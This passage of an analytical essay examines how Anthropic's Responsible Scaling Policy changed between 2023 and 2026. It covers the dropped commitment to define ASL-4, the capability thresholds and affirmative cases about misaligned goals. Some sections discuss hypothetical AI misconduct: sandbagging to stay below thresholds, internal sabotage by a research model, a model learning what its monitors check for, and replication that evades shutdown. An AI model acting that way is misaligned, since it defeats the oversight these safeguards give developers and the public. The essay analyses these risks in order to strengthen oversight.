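In version 2.0, Anthropic's only promise about safeguards was to specify those for automated AI research more precisely once a model could perform a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic called this level of ability a checkpoint.

The changelog of version 2.0 has eleven headed entries, and none mentions the promise to define ASL-4. Anthropic introduced them as "the most notable changes", so it did not claim the list was complete. In the same version, however, it committed to recording "any differences" in a change log whenever it amended the policy. A charitable explanation is that Anthropic thought the promise continued in new vocabulary, with "thresholds" replacing "levels". Its next changelog gives this some support.

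### Version 2.1: the end of the clause

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic added thresholds that would call for more than ASL-3 protection, as it had said it would. In the changelog, under the heading "Iterative Commitment", it also wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models. "Not to maintain" implies that Anthropic considered the promise still in force until then, even though the policy text had omitted it for more than five months. The entry covers only the narrow promise to define evaluations. Neither this changelog nor the previous one mentions the announcement's promise to write the measures.

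Anthropic removed the clause on the grounds that keeping it would "add unnecessary complexity because Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The premise is sound. In version 2.1, CBRN-4, which covers help to state weapons programmes, was expected to require the ASL-4 standards. AI R&D-4, which covers automating entry-level AI research, requires ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. A model could also pass a threshold in biology while still far from any in AI research. Anthropic therefore does not reach ASL-3 at a single moment or have a single next level to define.

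But the premise supports rewording the promise rather than ending it. Anthropic could have kept the same lead time within each field by promising, for example, to write the next biological threshold and its tests before training a model past the current one. Version 2.1 already pairs its thresholds this way, with two for weapons and two for AI research. The changelog does not explain why a promise in that form would have been too complex.

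Anthropic replaced the promise with two commitments. One was to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards, and to add any threshold for which the new safeguards would not be enough. This is broader than the old clause because it covers every field at once. It is weaker in other ways, because Anthropic could conclude that no new threshold was needed, could do the work "in parallel" with the upgrade, and did not have to prepare tests beforehand.

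Anthropic also committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible, and at minimum before training or deploying" a model that reaches it. Unlike the 2023 wording about evaluations, this clause clearly covers safeguards, but its deadline comes one level later.

A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon roughly meets the ASL-3 threshold for weapons. Under the narrow reading of the 2023 policy, Anthropic could not train past that point until it had described ASL-4 abilities in writing and had a way to test for them. Under version 2.1, it could continue with ASL-3 protections and leave the ASL-4 standards undefined, as long as it defined them before training or deploying a model that could give the same help to a state's weapons team.

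The later deadline is harder to apply because Anthropic has to know in advance that a model will reach the threshold. If it discovers the ability in a finished model, the deadline for describing the safeguards has already passed. The policy partly addresses this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever Anthropic cannot show that it falls short, so doubt alone should trigger the work. But this does not help with preparation time. In 2023 Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need several years of planning, and if a requirement is written just before it applies, outsiders cannot judge whether the planning is on course.

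Anthropic argued in 2023 that people who write a standard later will know more, and Evan Hubinger argued that a premature standard is easy to game. Both arguments support leaving the ASL-4 standard undefined while the science is immature. They do not obviously support removing the deadline by which Anthropic had to define the standard or stop training, which had put pressure on the company to write it.

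### What existed when Anthropic activated ASL-3

The clause became relevant in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan had told *TIME* that the model did better than its predecessors in internal tests at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic tightened its security against theft of the model's weights and deployed classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs for content related to such weapons. It called the move "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protection but could not clearly rule it out. It also announced that it had "ruled out" a need for the ASL-4 Standard.

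Version 2.2, effective from 14 May, was the policy in force. The state of ASL-4 in that version was as follows.

| Part of ASL-4 | What version 2.2 contains |
|---|---|
| Abilities: weapons | A threshold (CBRN-4) |
| Abilities: AI research | A threshold (AI R&D-5) that calls for at least ASL-4 security |
| Abilities: cyberattack and self-replication, both in the 2023 sketch | No threshold; cyberattack is under "ongoing assessment", and replication appears only in connection with the checkpoint |
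| Warning-sign tests | The two-to-eight-hour software checkpoint, for AI research; none for CBRN-4 |
| ASL-4 Security Standard | One phrase: it "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries" |
| ASL-4 Deployment Standard | Nothing; Anthropic plans to say more in "a future update" |

Anthropic had therefore defined ASL-4 capabilities in two areas but had not written the ASL-4 measures. It did not keep its promise if the promise was the one in the announcement, or if "define" in "define ASL-4" has the meaning Anthropic gave it in practice for ASL-3.

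It is harder to say whether Anthropic kept its promise about evaluations. The checkpoint is a warning sign for AI research, because Anthropic judged that a model below it could not have reached either AI research threshold. For weapons, the policy requires "empirical tests that provide strong evidence" before Anthropic concludes that a model falls short of a threshold. If Anthropic followed this procedure, it had some tests for CBRN-4 when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy does not show whether it had them before the model's training passed the ASL-3 warning signs, which was the 2023 deadline. Version 1.0 also did not clearly oblige Anthropic to publish such tests, and Anthropic had published none for misuse even at ASL-3.

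Anthropic could rule out the need for the ASL-4 standard before defining it, because the trigger is what the model can do. It could show that Claude Opus 4 fell short of CBRN-4 without knowing which safeguards it would otherwise have needed. The missing definition would have mattered if Anthropic had been unable to show this. Version 2.2 sets out how Anthropic judges whether its safeguards are good enough and what it does with a model it cannot yet protect, but both procedures refer only to ASL-3. They allow temporary measures that give "the same level of assurance" as the full standard. Nobody could have judged such a substitute for ASL-4, since there was no standard to compare it with.

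It is a weak defence to say that the 2023 deadline never arrived because Anthropic had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection. Anthropic had tied the deadline to warning signs so that it would not have to wait for certainty, and the 2023 policy let it set a warning aside only after confirming that the model was not close to the next level of risk. Anthropic did not claim to have confirmed this. The argument does not appear in the replies that Obsolete printed either.

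### The charge of a quiet retreat

Lovely published the article on the day of the release. He quoted the promise to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", noted that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4, and concluded that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest commitments. He also asked what a commitment means if a company can take it back without public scrutiny.

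Before Lovely's article was published, an Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. That revision used ASLs to refer to sets of safeguards and no longer required Anthropic to define standards for future levels in advance. The spokesperson also mentioned the past versions on Anthropic's website, which include descriptions of major changes. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the current policy did not contain.

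Anthropic is right about the thresholds, which refutes the claim that ASL-4 had no public definition at all. Lovely's rejoinder is also correct, at least about the published text. He summarizes the promise as a commitment not to release an ASL-3 model until Anthropic had worked out what ASL-4 meant. That is too lenient in one respect, because the 2023 deadline applied to training and would have arrived earlier.

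The reference to October 2024 is the weakest part of Anthropic's answer. Anthropic changed the meaning of "ASL" in that revision, but still promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds and to assess any ASL-3 model against them. According to its changelog, it gave up the old commitment in March 2025. The spokesperson would have had a better defence by citing the March entry, which records the decision and the reason for it. A reader of the article made this point in a comment, noting that Anthropic had replaced the promise rather than simply deleted it, and had recorded the change at the very end of version 2.1 and, "albeit not so explicitly", on its website.

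Whether the retreat was quiet depends on which of Anthropic's accounts one reads. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, counts a change to a commitment as silent if someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn of it. By that test, the March 2025 change was not silent, because the changelog names the commitment and gives the direction of the change. The October 2024 change probably was, since Anthropic removed every 2023 wording and mentioned none of them in its account. The policy page falls in between because it mentions the new commitment but not the loss of the old one.

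Lovely first wrote that the version history did not disclose the change. He later corrected this, acknowledging that the page links to a redline (a copy of the policy with its changes marked) that discusses it. Zhu found Anthropic redlines only from version 2.2 onward, so the linked PDF may have been a marked-up version 2.2, whose changelog repeats the March entry. If so, it would have contained the explanation but would not have marked the removal as a new change.

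Anthropic was not unusual in this. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found that the companies' own accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts. The accounts left out weakenings (70%) more often than strengthenings (52%). These figures need some caution because an AI system of the Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no other person coded the changes independently.

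The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, and cited the amendment procedure. That procedure specifies who decides on changes, without limiting the changes they can make. Obsolete suggested that Anthropic should flag more clearly any change that needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no change needs it. The article also questioned whether the Trust was at full strength. *TIME* had reported that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when the article appeared.

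Under version 2.2, employees can anonymously report suspected breaches, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must tell the board about any that pose a material risk. But the amendment had removed the old clause by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so failing to meet it was not a breach that anyone could report.

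## The capability thresholds that replaced the ASL-4 sketch

By May 2025 Anthropic's policy had four Capability Thresholds, two for weapons and two for AI research. Only the AI research thresholds required an argument about misaligned goals, meaning aims a model pursues that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. The 2023 sketch of ASL-4 would have required such an argument whichever dangerous capability the model had reached.

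Anthropic had made three guesses at what would make a model ASL-4. The first was misuse, roughly on the scale where releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. The table shows what had become of each guess by March 2025, when Anthropic published version 2.1.

| 2023 guess at ASL-4 | Closest equivalent in version 2.1 | Argument about the model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the main national security threat in some field | CBRN-4 for weapons; no threshold for cyberattack | Not mentioned |
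| The model can replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely | No threshold; one of the risks behind a software-engineering checkpoint | Not mentioned |
| The model's weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme | AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | Required at AI R&D-4, expected at AI R&D-5 |

### Replication becomes a checkpoint

Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic had to pause training if a model passed the replication tests and the ASL-3 containment measures were not ready. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. The placeholder tasks of 2023 were about as long, so the difficulty changed less than what Anthropic must do when a model passes. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic has to test it for the full AI research threshold and publish an update on its progress. Anthropic only "aims" to have met the ASL-3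 security standard by then, or to be close, and training can continue in the meantime.

Anthropic explained that it had made replication a trigger in 2023 to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the abilities it had been testing for, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3. The first version gives this some support, because Anthropic wrote there that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive in the real world or to overcome even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights, and that the danger therefore came mainly from human thieves.

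But if those levels were too low, there should presumably be a threshold at some higher level of replication ability, and neither version 2.0 nor version 2.1 has one. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to update its list of thresholds at the checkpoint to cover additional risks. In version 2.1, it promised only to begin testing for "any additional risks" at that point, and moved the review of the list to the next upgrade of its safeguards.

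Anthropic also does not need to test a model below the checkpoint for either AI research threshold. The exemption is sensible for the threshold about doing a researcher's job, which involves many tasks longer than a few hours. It is less safe for the threshold about sharply accelerating AI progress, because a system might do that by making experienced researchers far more productive, even if it did badly at long tasks on its own.

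### The entry-level researcher

In version 2.0, a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could either "fully automate" the job of a junior, "remote-only" researcher at Anthropic or bring about a "dramatic acceleration" of effective scaling. "Remote-only" restricts the comparison to work that a person can do entirely through a computer. Anthropic said it added the threshold because rapid and unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate models and deal with the risks, and because automated AI research might be an early sign that research in other fields could be automated too. In 2023 it had worried about what a malicious programme would do with stolen weights, but the new threshold also covers Anthropic's own use of the model.

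Version 2.1 split the two conditions into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for dramatic acceleration. In version 2.0, Anthropic had said only that it expected to require a case about misaligned goals. Version 2.1 made that case a firm requirement at AI R&D-4. Anthropic had also expected either condition to call for protection against theft by states, but version 2.1 required only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4 and kept the stronger protection as the minimum for AI R&D-5.

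Two details of the wording make the new thresholds harder to apply. Version 2.0 said that Anthropic would assess the entry-level condition "by performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1 omits the phrase, so the text no longer indicates what would count as evidence. The definitions also don't guarantee that a model reaches AI R&D-4 before AI R&D-5, although the numbering suggests it. A model that dramatically accelerated research but could not do everything a junior colleague does would cross AI R&D-5, where the case about goals is expected, without crossing AI R&D-4, where it is required.

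### The arithmetic of "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic put a number on dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if the world's most capable model gains, in one year, as much effective training compute as it would have gained in two years at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. The calculation, which Anthropic set out in a footnote to version 2.0, starts from three estimates of yearly growth:

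- the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold;
- better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold;
- improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, were worth a further 3-fold.

These gains multiply, because a better algorithm gets more out of every unit of computing power. The total is 4.2 × 2.8 × 3, or about 35-fold a year. The threshold is two such years of progress, or 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounds to "~1000x".

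Doubling the rate of progress therefore means squaring the yearly factor, so a 70-fold gain in one year would fall far short. Rounding to a thousandfold gain makes the threshold slightly easier to reach, and so slightly more cautious, because that gain equals about 1.94 average years of progress instead of 2.

The last number, for post-training improvements, has the weakest support, because the footnote cites published estimates for the first two but calls this one an "informal estimate". If these improvements gave a 2-fold gain a year, the threshold would be about 550, and if they gave a 4-fold gain, it would be about 2,200. Anthropic explained in the same document that it scheduled part of its testing by the calendar because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements.

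The figures also show why Anthropic worried about keeping up with progress. It ran a full assessment after every fourfold gain in effective compute, which it planned to track during pretraining (the main training run), and it hoped to finish each round of tests within about a month. Leaving out the post-training factor, average progress would bring a fourfold gain about every seven months, and twice that pace would bring one in a little over three months.

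The definition describes progress in the world's best model regardless of the cause, which is a larger problem than any of its numbers. In an extraordinary year, a surge in spending on chips and good ideas from human researchers could together meet the threshold with little help from automation. Conversely, automated research might contribute a great deal while growth in computing power slowed, so that overall progress looked ordinary.

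Anthropic later dealt with both cases. In version 3.4, of July 2026, the doubling counts only if automation is plausibly substantially responsible for it. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold is not crossed, because the trend might simply continue. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also stopped using the entry-level researcher as a yardstick. The alternative condition is now met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Models would have crossed the version 2.1 threshold much earlier.

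### Weapons beyond the novice

The original weapons threshold, renamed CBRN-3 in version 2.1, concerns people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic judges a model against what such a person could achieve with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams, for instance by designing new weapons or removing technical barriers.

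In an appendix, Anthropic gave a working definition of the threshold, which is met when the model enables a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This is easier to test than the 2023 guess, which depended on whether security professionals regarded AI as the main source of danger in a field. But the definition covers only biology, while the threshold's name also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

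### Where the demand for evidence about goals applies

Under the wording in force, the policy required an argument that a model was not pursuing misaligned goals only because of the model's ability in AI research. A model that reached CBRN-4 would be expected to need the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards, which concern misuse and theft, but the policy did not require such an argument for it. Nor did it require one for a model that could carry out destructive cyberattacks, an ability that Anthropic was still assessing, or for one that could earn money and run copies of itself. Anthropic could still make the argument voluntarily or put it into the ASL-4 Deployment Standard, which it had not yet written.

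This choice makes sense because a model with misaligned goals needs an opportunity to act on them, and a model doing AI research inside an AI company has unusually good ones. It writes code that runs on the company's systems, and it may help to train its successors and produce the evidence about whether they are safe. Anthropic made the connection explicit in the change log for version 2.2, where it explained that the threat models for AI R&D-4 generally do not depend on stolen weights and instead involve "autonomous internal sabotage". With a weapons threshold, the harmful intention comes from the person using the model, so filters and security are the natural defence. The model itself might know a great deal of biology but be unable to pursue any plan for more than a few minutes.

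The choice also uses AI research ability as a proxy for general autonomy. A system able to fully replace a junior researcher could plan, program and correct its own mistakes, so it could probably do much else. If models reached the threshold before becoming dangerous in other ways, the demand would already apply to them.

That threshold might not come first, though, because "fully automate" is a high bar. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's work, with a person doing the rest, would fall below it but could have nearly all the access that makes sabotage possible. The danger depends on how much people rely on a model and what it can access, and a company can extend both long before the model matches an employee in every respect. The gap is even clearer for replication. If a model can keep itself running against its owners' wishes, its goals matter a great deal, whether or not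 it is good at AI research.

Anthropic conceded much of this in its later wording. Version 3.4 has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expected the threshold to apply mostly within major AI companies at first and perhaps to governments later. So the 2025 policy was probably right about where the danger would appear first but set the trigger too high.

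### From passing a test to arguing from a distance

Version 2.0 also replaced predefined tests with an argument about how far a model is from each threshold. Anthropic said that it was difficult to get the board to approve tests that kept changing, and that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative" compared with the real threshold of concern.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that its evaluators had used different tests from the placeholders in the 2023 policy, and that it had been unclear how and where to record the change. Anthropic thought the new tests were more accurate, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

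Under the new procedure, Anthropic has to make a case that the model is far enough from each threshold. The case has four parts:

1. **Threat models.** Anthropic maps the most likely and most serious ways the ability could lead to harm, and argues that it has not overlooked a substantial one.
2. **Tests.** It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and explains why they came out as they did.
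3. **Elicitation.** It shows that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot get sufficiently useful results. They work on versions of the model without safety training, which might otherwise hide what it can do.
4. **Forecasts.** It estimates informally how likely further training and better techniques are to raise the results before the next round.

Staff put the evidence into a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is convincing. If they decide to deploy the model, they first share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is below the threshold, it acts as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic calls this argument an "affirmative case" too, but it is about what a model cannot do, not about its goals.

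On paper, this puts the burden of proof in the right place. In 2023 a model counted as safe until a test showed it was dangerous, and no test would have caught a danger nobody had foreseen. From 2024, doubt about a model's safety counted against it. But nobody outside Anthropic can say in advance what result would make the argument fail. Anthropic said it would describe such results where possible in its public updates, but it did not have to specify them before the tests.

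This matters especially for the case about goals, because Anthropic has to make that case only if it judges the model capable enough. A model that hid its research ability would stay below AI R&D-4, and Anthropic would not have to examine its goals. Training the model on the task should expose most such concealment. But the elicitation requirement uses an outside attacker as its standard, and the four criteria do not mention a model that underperforms on purpose, although Anthropic had raised that possibility in 2023.

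### The reaction in October 2024

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, lowered its score for Anthropic from 2.2 to 1.9 after the rewrite. Its main complaint was that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with qualitative descriptions. The company now stated which abilities it wanted to detect and what its safeguards should achieve, but gave few details of the tests or the safeguards. Outsiders therefore had to trust Anthropic on points they might otherwise have checked.

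The two texts support much of this. In 2023 Anthropic promised that experts would spend many dozens of hours attacking an ASL-3 model on each topic before its release, and that records of the model's inputs and outputs would be kept for at least 30 days. In version 2.0 Anthropic expressly declined to fix the number of hours or the pass mark, and asked for "any necessary retention of logs". The thresholds lost less precision than the safeguards did. Anthropic never published misuse tests for the first version, so the only numerical threshold it gave up was the one for replication. Version 2.0 was also more specific in places, for example about which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop.

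In online discussion of the new version, one critic argued that Anthropic had replaced red lines with the personal judgement of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and of Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer. Amodei had a strong commercial reason to release models. Another commenter pointed out that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the two men can only approve or reject a report in which staff have already argued that a model falls short of the thresholds. On this reading they gained a veto but no power to declare a dangerous model safe. The critic accepted both corrections but maintained that the old triggers had at least aimed to be objective, and that Anthropic had now written into its policy the subjective judgement it had probably relied on all along.

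The reply is right about the procedure but may overestimate the protection it gives. The staff who write the report work for the people who judge it, and the policy provides for outside experts' views but doesn't make the decision depend on them. The critic also has a fair point that even a badly designed test with a pass mark requires the company to explain itself when a model passes, whereas a weak argument goes unnoticed unless somebody examines it.

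The defender conceded that version 2.0 was weaker in one respect. If a model turned out to need ASL-3 protection that was not ready, version 2.0 let Anthropic use interim measures offering the same level of assurance, with no deadline for replacing them. The 2023 policy had required Anthropic to stop supplying a deployed model to new customers if it had underestimated the model's abilities, and in an emergency to carry out a detailed post-mortem and change the policy.

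The critic also objected that Anthropic had demoted replication without explanation and replaced it with a much riskier ability. Anthropic had given its reason in the change log, but it published no analysis to support the claim that the earlier levels were harmless. The substitution added little risk if Anthropic prepared stronger safeguards as soon as a model reached the checkpoint, but a model could become considerably more autonomous before any new protection was due if Anthropic waited for the full AI research threshold.

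The critic also questioned the requirement to explain test results, thinking that for most tests nobody could yet say why a model behaved as it did. Anthropic did not say what kind of explanation it wanted. Evaluators might only need to read through the model's attempts and check that it failed for lack of skill, not because of a broken tool or a badly worded task. Or they might need to explain what in the model produced the result, which is the kind of question interpretability research tries to answer.

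## From interpretability to an affirmative case about misaligned goals

Neither "interpretability" nor "interpretable" appears anywhere in versions 2.0, 2.1 or 2.2 of the policy, including the footnotes, appendices and change logs. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it removed the whole sketch of ASL-4, which had included interpretability. The change log does not mention this. Anthropic broke no promise by dropping the sketch, but people who relied on the company's own account of the rewrite would not have learned that the policy no longer mentioned interpretability.

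Anthropic kept the idea of an affirmative case about a model's own conduct but moved it into one cell of a table, among the safeguards for AI research.

### The clause and its wordings

In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that once a model crossed the AI research threshold, it expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals, made "with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". Anthropic did not explain this last phrase, which probably means that someone would be responsible for the argument and the protections it relied on. In a footnote, Anthropic put off the details until models reached the software checkpoint.

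In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped "strong" and the phrase about accountability, and wrote "we will develop an affirmative case" for the entry-level researcher threshold, AI R&D-4. In the case, Anthropic has to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks" from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it has "mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". It will describe, "as relevant", evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, mitigations such as monitoring, and Anthropic's overall reasoning. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic still says only that it expects to require a case. Version 2.2 repeats the clause word for word.

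| | 2023 sketch (version 1.0) | Version 2.0 | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any ASL-4 model | Models past the AI research threshold | Models at AI R&D-4 |
| Force of the words | "a possible sketch" | "we also expect" | "we will develop" |
| What the case must show | Models "will not" try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe | Nothing specific; the case is "about the risk" | Anthropic has brought the main risks to "acceptable levels" |
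| Evidence | Interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations | None named | Capabilities, alignment, mitigations and reasoning, "as relevant" |
| Who checks | Outside auditors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

In these versions Anthropic also uses "affirmative case" for the argument in a Capability Report, and for the argument in a Safeguards Report that it has put the required protections in place. The phrase appears several times in version 2.0, but only one of those passages concerns what a model might try to do on its own initiative.

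Anthropic gave much more guidance on the other two arguments. It listed four criteria for judging capabilities, seven for the ASL-3 deployment safeguards and four for ASL-3 security. For the case about goals, version 2.0 has no criteria, and version 2.1 has only the two tasks and the list of evidence. The difference is clearest in how complete each argument must be. Anthropic has to argue that it has examined every substantial threat from a dangerous capability, but for misaligned goals it has to cover only the risks it judges most immediate and relevant.

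### From "will not" to "acceptable levels"

The change loosens the standard Anthropic must meet. In 2023 the case had to show that the model would not try to act against its developers. From 2025 it could rely on the whole arrangement, including the people and software monitoring the model. Anthropic could concede that a model might have bad aims and still make its case, provided the model would probably fail or get caught if it acted on them.

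A short formula shows how much room this gives. Anthropic included it in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a post that Roger Grosse wrote for the company's Alignment Science blog in November 2024:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe, given misaligned)

The 2023 wording concerns the first factor on the right, and the 2025 wording concerns the product. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the safeguards and causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then one in ten thousand. A developer who studied only the model's goals, and assumed a misaligned model would always cause a catastrophe, would have to be 99.99% sure its goals were good to reach the same figure.

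The change made sense because a binding rule with the 2023 wording would have required something that nobody knew how to do. Grosse wrote that it would be better to demonstrate directly that a model is not malign, but that he knew of no promising strategy for doing so in general.

But Anthropic did not say what an acceptable level is, either as a probability or by comparison with other risks. The clause's wording also assumes success, since Anthropic undertakes to explain "how" it has mitigated the risks but not to show that it has. A company can write such an explanation even if its mitigations are inadequate, so the strictness of the clause depends on whoever reads the explanation.

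The 2025 clause is broader than the 2023 sketch in one respect. The sketch covered only attempts to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The 2025 clause could also cover a model that quietly skewed research results because of its own preferences, without attempting either, if Anthropic counted that risk among the most relevant.

### What counts as evidence

The rules on evidence also became looser. The 2023 sketch called for progress in three sciences together. In 2025 Anthropic listed four headings and added "as relevant", so it may leave out a heading it thinks does not apply. Anthropic can still include interpretability but does not have to. A finding about a model's internal features would count as evidence on alignment, and a monitor that reads those features would count as a mitigation.

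The 2023 sketch left open whether strong monitoring could make up for a weak case. The list in version 2.1 makes monitoring part of the case, so strong monitoring can make up for weaknesses in the other parts, as long as the people who judge the argument accept this.

Evidence about a model's capabilities can also help, in a way the 2023 wording did not clearly allow. Anthropic could argue that a model is too poor at deception, or too forgetful over long tasks, to carry out a plan against the company, whatever its goals. While models have these limits, this is probably the most reliable evidence available. It weakens as models improve, and is already much weaker for a model that can do a researcher's whole job.

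### Firmer words and inside judges

The affirmative case about goals was a guess in 2023 and a forecast in 2024, so Anthropic could have abandoned it without breaking its policy. From 31 March 2025, the policy required Anthropic to produce a case for any model that reached AI R&D-4.

Even so, the clause is less firm than "we will" suggests. It has no deadline of its own and relies on the general rule that Anthropic must meet the Required Safeguards before it continues to deploy and train models above a threshold. Anthropic wrote the details of that rule with the ASL-3 standards in mind. A footnote in versions 2.0 to 2.2 also lets Anthropic lower the Required Safeguards, including the case about goals, if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including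 the risk from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

In its change log, Anthropic wrote that the March 2025 change "provided additional detail" on the safeguards. The company did add detail, but it also removed the word "strong" and the accountability requirement, and it left both removals out of the log. Losing "strong" may matter little, since nobody had defined it. The accountability requirement was more useful, because it was the only part of the clause about the people who would make the case.

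In 2023 Anthropic thought that outside audits should let others verify an ASL-4 developer's measures. From version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has satisfied its Required Safeguards. Anthropic does not say who judges the case about goals, but it is listed in the Required Safeguards column, so the same two people presumably do. Unlike the 2023 sketch, this arrangement names people who are answerable for the decision, but neither of them is independent of the company.

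Outsiders can advise on the decision but have no part in making it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the policy, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could report that Anthropic had failed to write a case, but judging the quality of a case would be outside the reviewer's task.

### One model under four versions

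Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that can fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model behaves well in every test, and Anthropic monitors its work closely, but nobody has any interpretability evidence about it.

Under version 1.0, the model would almost certainly have triggered the ASL-3 warning signs, because the placeholder tasks for replication were shorter and simpler than a researcher's job. It might also have come close to ASL-4, since a malicious AI programme that stole the weights could run thousands of copies as staff. If Anthropic judged that it had, training had to stop until the company had defined ASL-4 and put the containment measures in place. The 2023 sketch suggests that those measures might include progress in interpretability, and a case with no evidence of such progress would not fit the sketch. But version 1.0 says almost nothing definite about what was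 needed to resume training, and the board could have approved an ASL-4 standard without interpretability.

Under version 2.0, the model has crossed the AI research threshold. The only firm requirement is ASL-3 security, which protects the weights from theft but does little about the model's own behaviour. Anthropic also expects to require a strong affirmative case. Because the model is well past the software checkpoint, Anthropic should already have written the more precise requirements it promised by that point, and those requirements would determine what the model needs. If Anthropic had not written them, it would have broken that promise, but the model itself would need only the security standard.

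Version 2.1 requires Anthropic to make a case but does not require interpretability evidence. In this example, the model's abilities give little reassurance, and its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if it can recognise them, so the case has to rest mostly on monitoring. A careful judge would ask how much of the model's work the monitors cover, whether the model could learn what they look for, and whether it had helped to write their code. If the answers were good, the case could be reasonable without interpretability. If the monitoring were patchy, the case would need much stronger evidence about the model's aims. Behavioural tests alone might not provide it, so interpretability would matter a great deal in practice.

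Version 2.1 is less clear about what happens if Anthropic cannot make the case. It says that the company will restrict deployment and further scaling if it cannot show that it has met the required safeguards, but the passage describes only the ASL-3 deployment and security standards. A footnote adds that meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard alone is enough to continue training. On that reading, without a case about a model's goals, Anthropic might be unable to use the model but could still train a more capable one. This gap matters because the 2023 concern was that a model might influence how its developers train its successors.

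Version 2.2 keeps the same clause but narrows the security standard. ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic presumably meant human employees. But a model that does a researcher's job may well have the same access, and if it were treated as an insider, ASL-3 security would not have to stop it. The change makes the case about goals more important, which had become the main protection against sabotage by the model itself.

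The public might also never see the argument. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports when it deploys a model, but for models used only in training or in limited deployments, it expected that it would "likely" share evaluation details with a US government body instead. A model used as an internal researcher could fall under that exception.

### An interpretability case on paper

Outside the policy, Anthropic worked out what a case built on interpretability might look like. Grosse's post describes a hypothetical developer that wants to deploy an ASL-4 model. The developer cannot rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe in some field, such as cyberattacks. It also cannot rule out that the model could sabotage the organisation, hide its abilities or aims during testing, or undermine the checks it takes part in.

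The post sketches three ways to argue for safety anyway. According to the post, nothing in it is "a commitment or a plan", and Grosse thought none of the sketches fully succeeds. It also says that Anthropic "has committed" to define ASL-4 by the time a model triggers ASL-3, although version 2.0 had removed that wording the month before. This supports the charitable explanation for the missing change-log entry, which is that people at Anthropic thought the promise was still in force.

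The interpretability sketch uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The hypothetical developer proceeds as follows:

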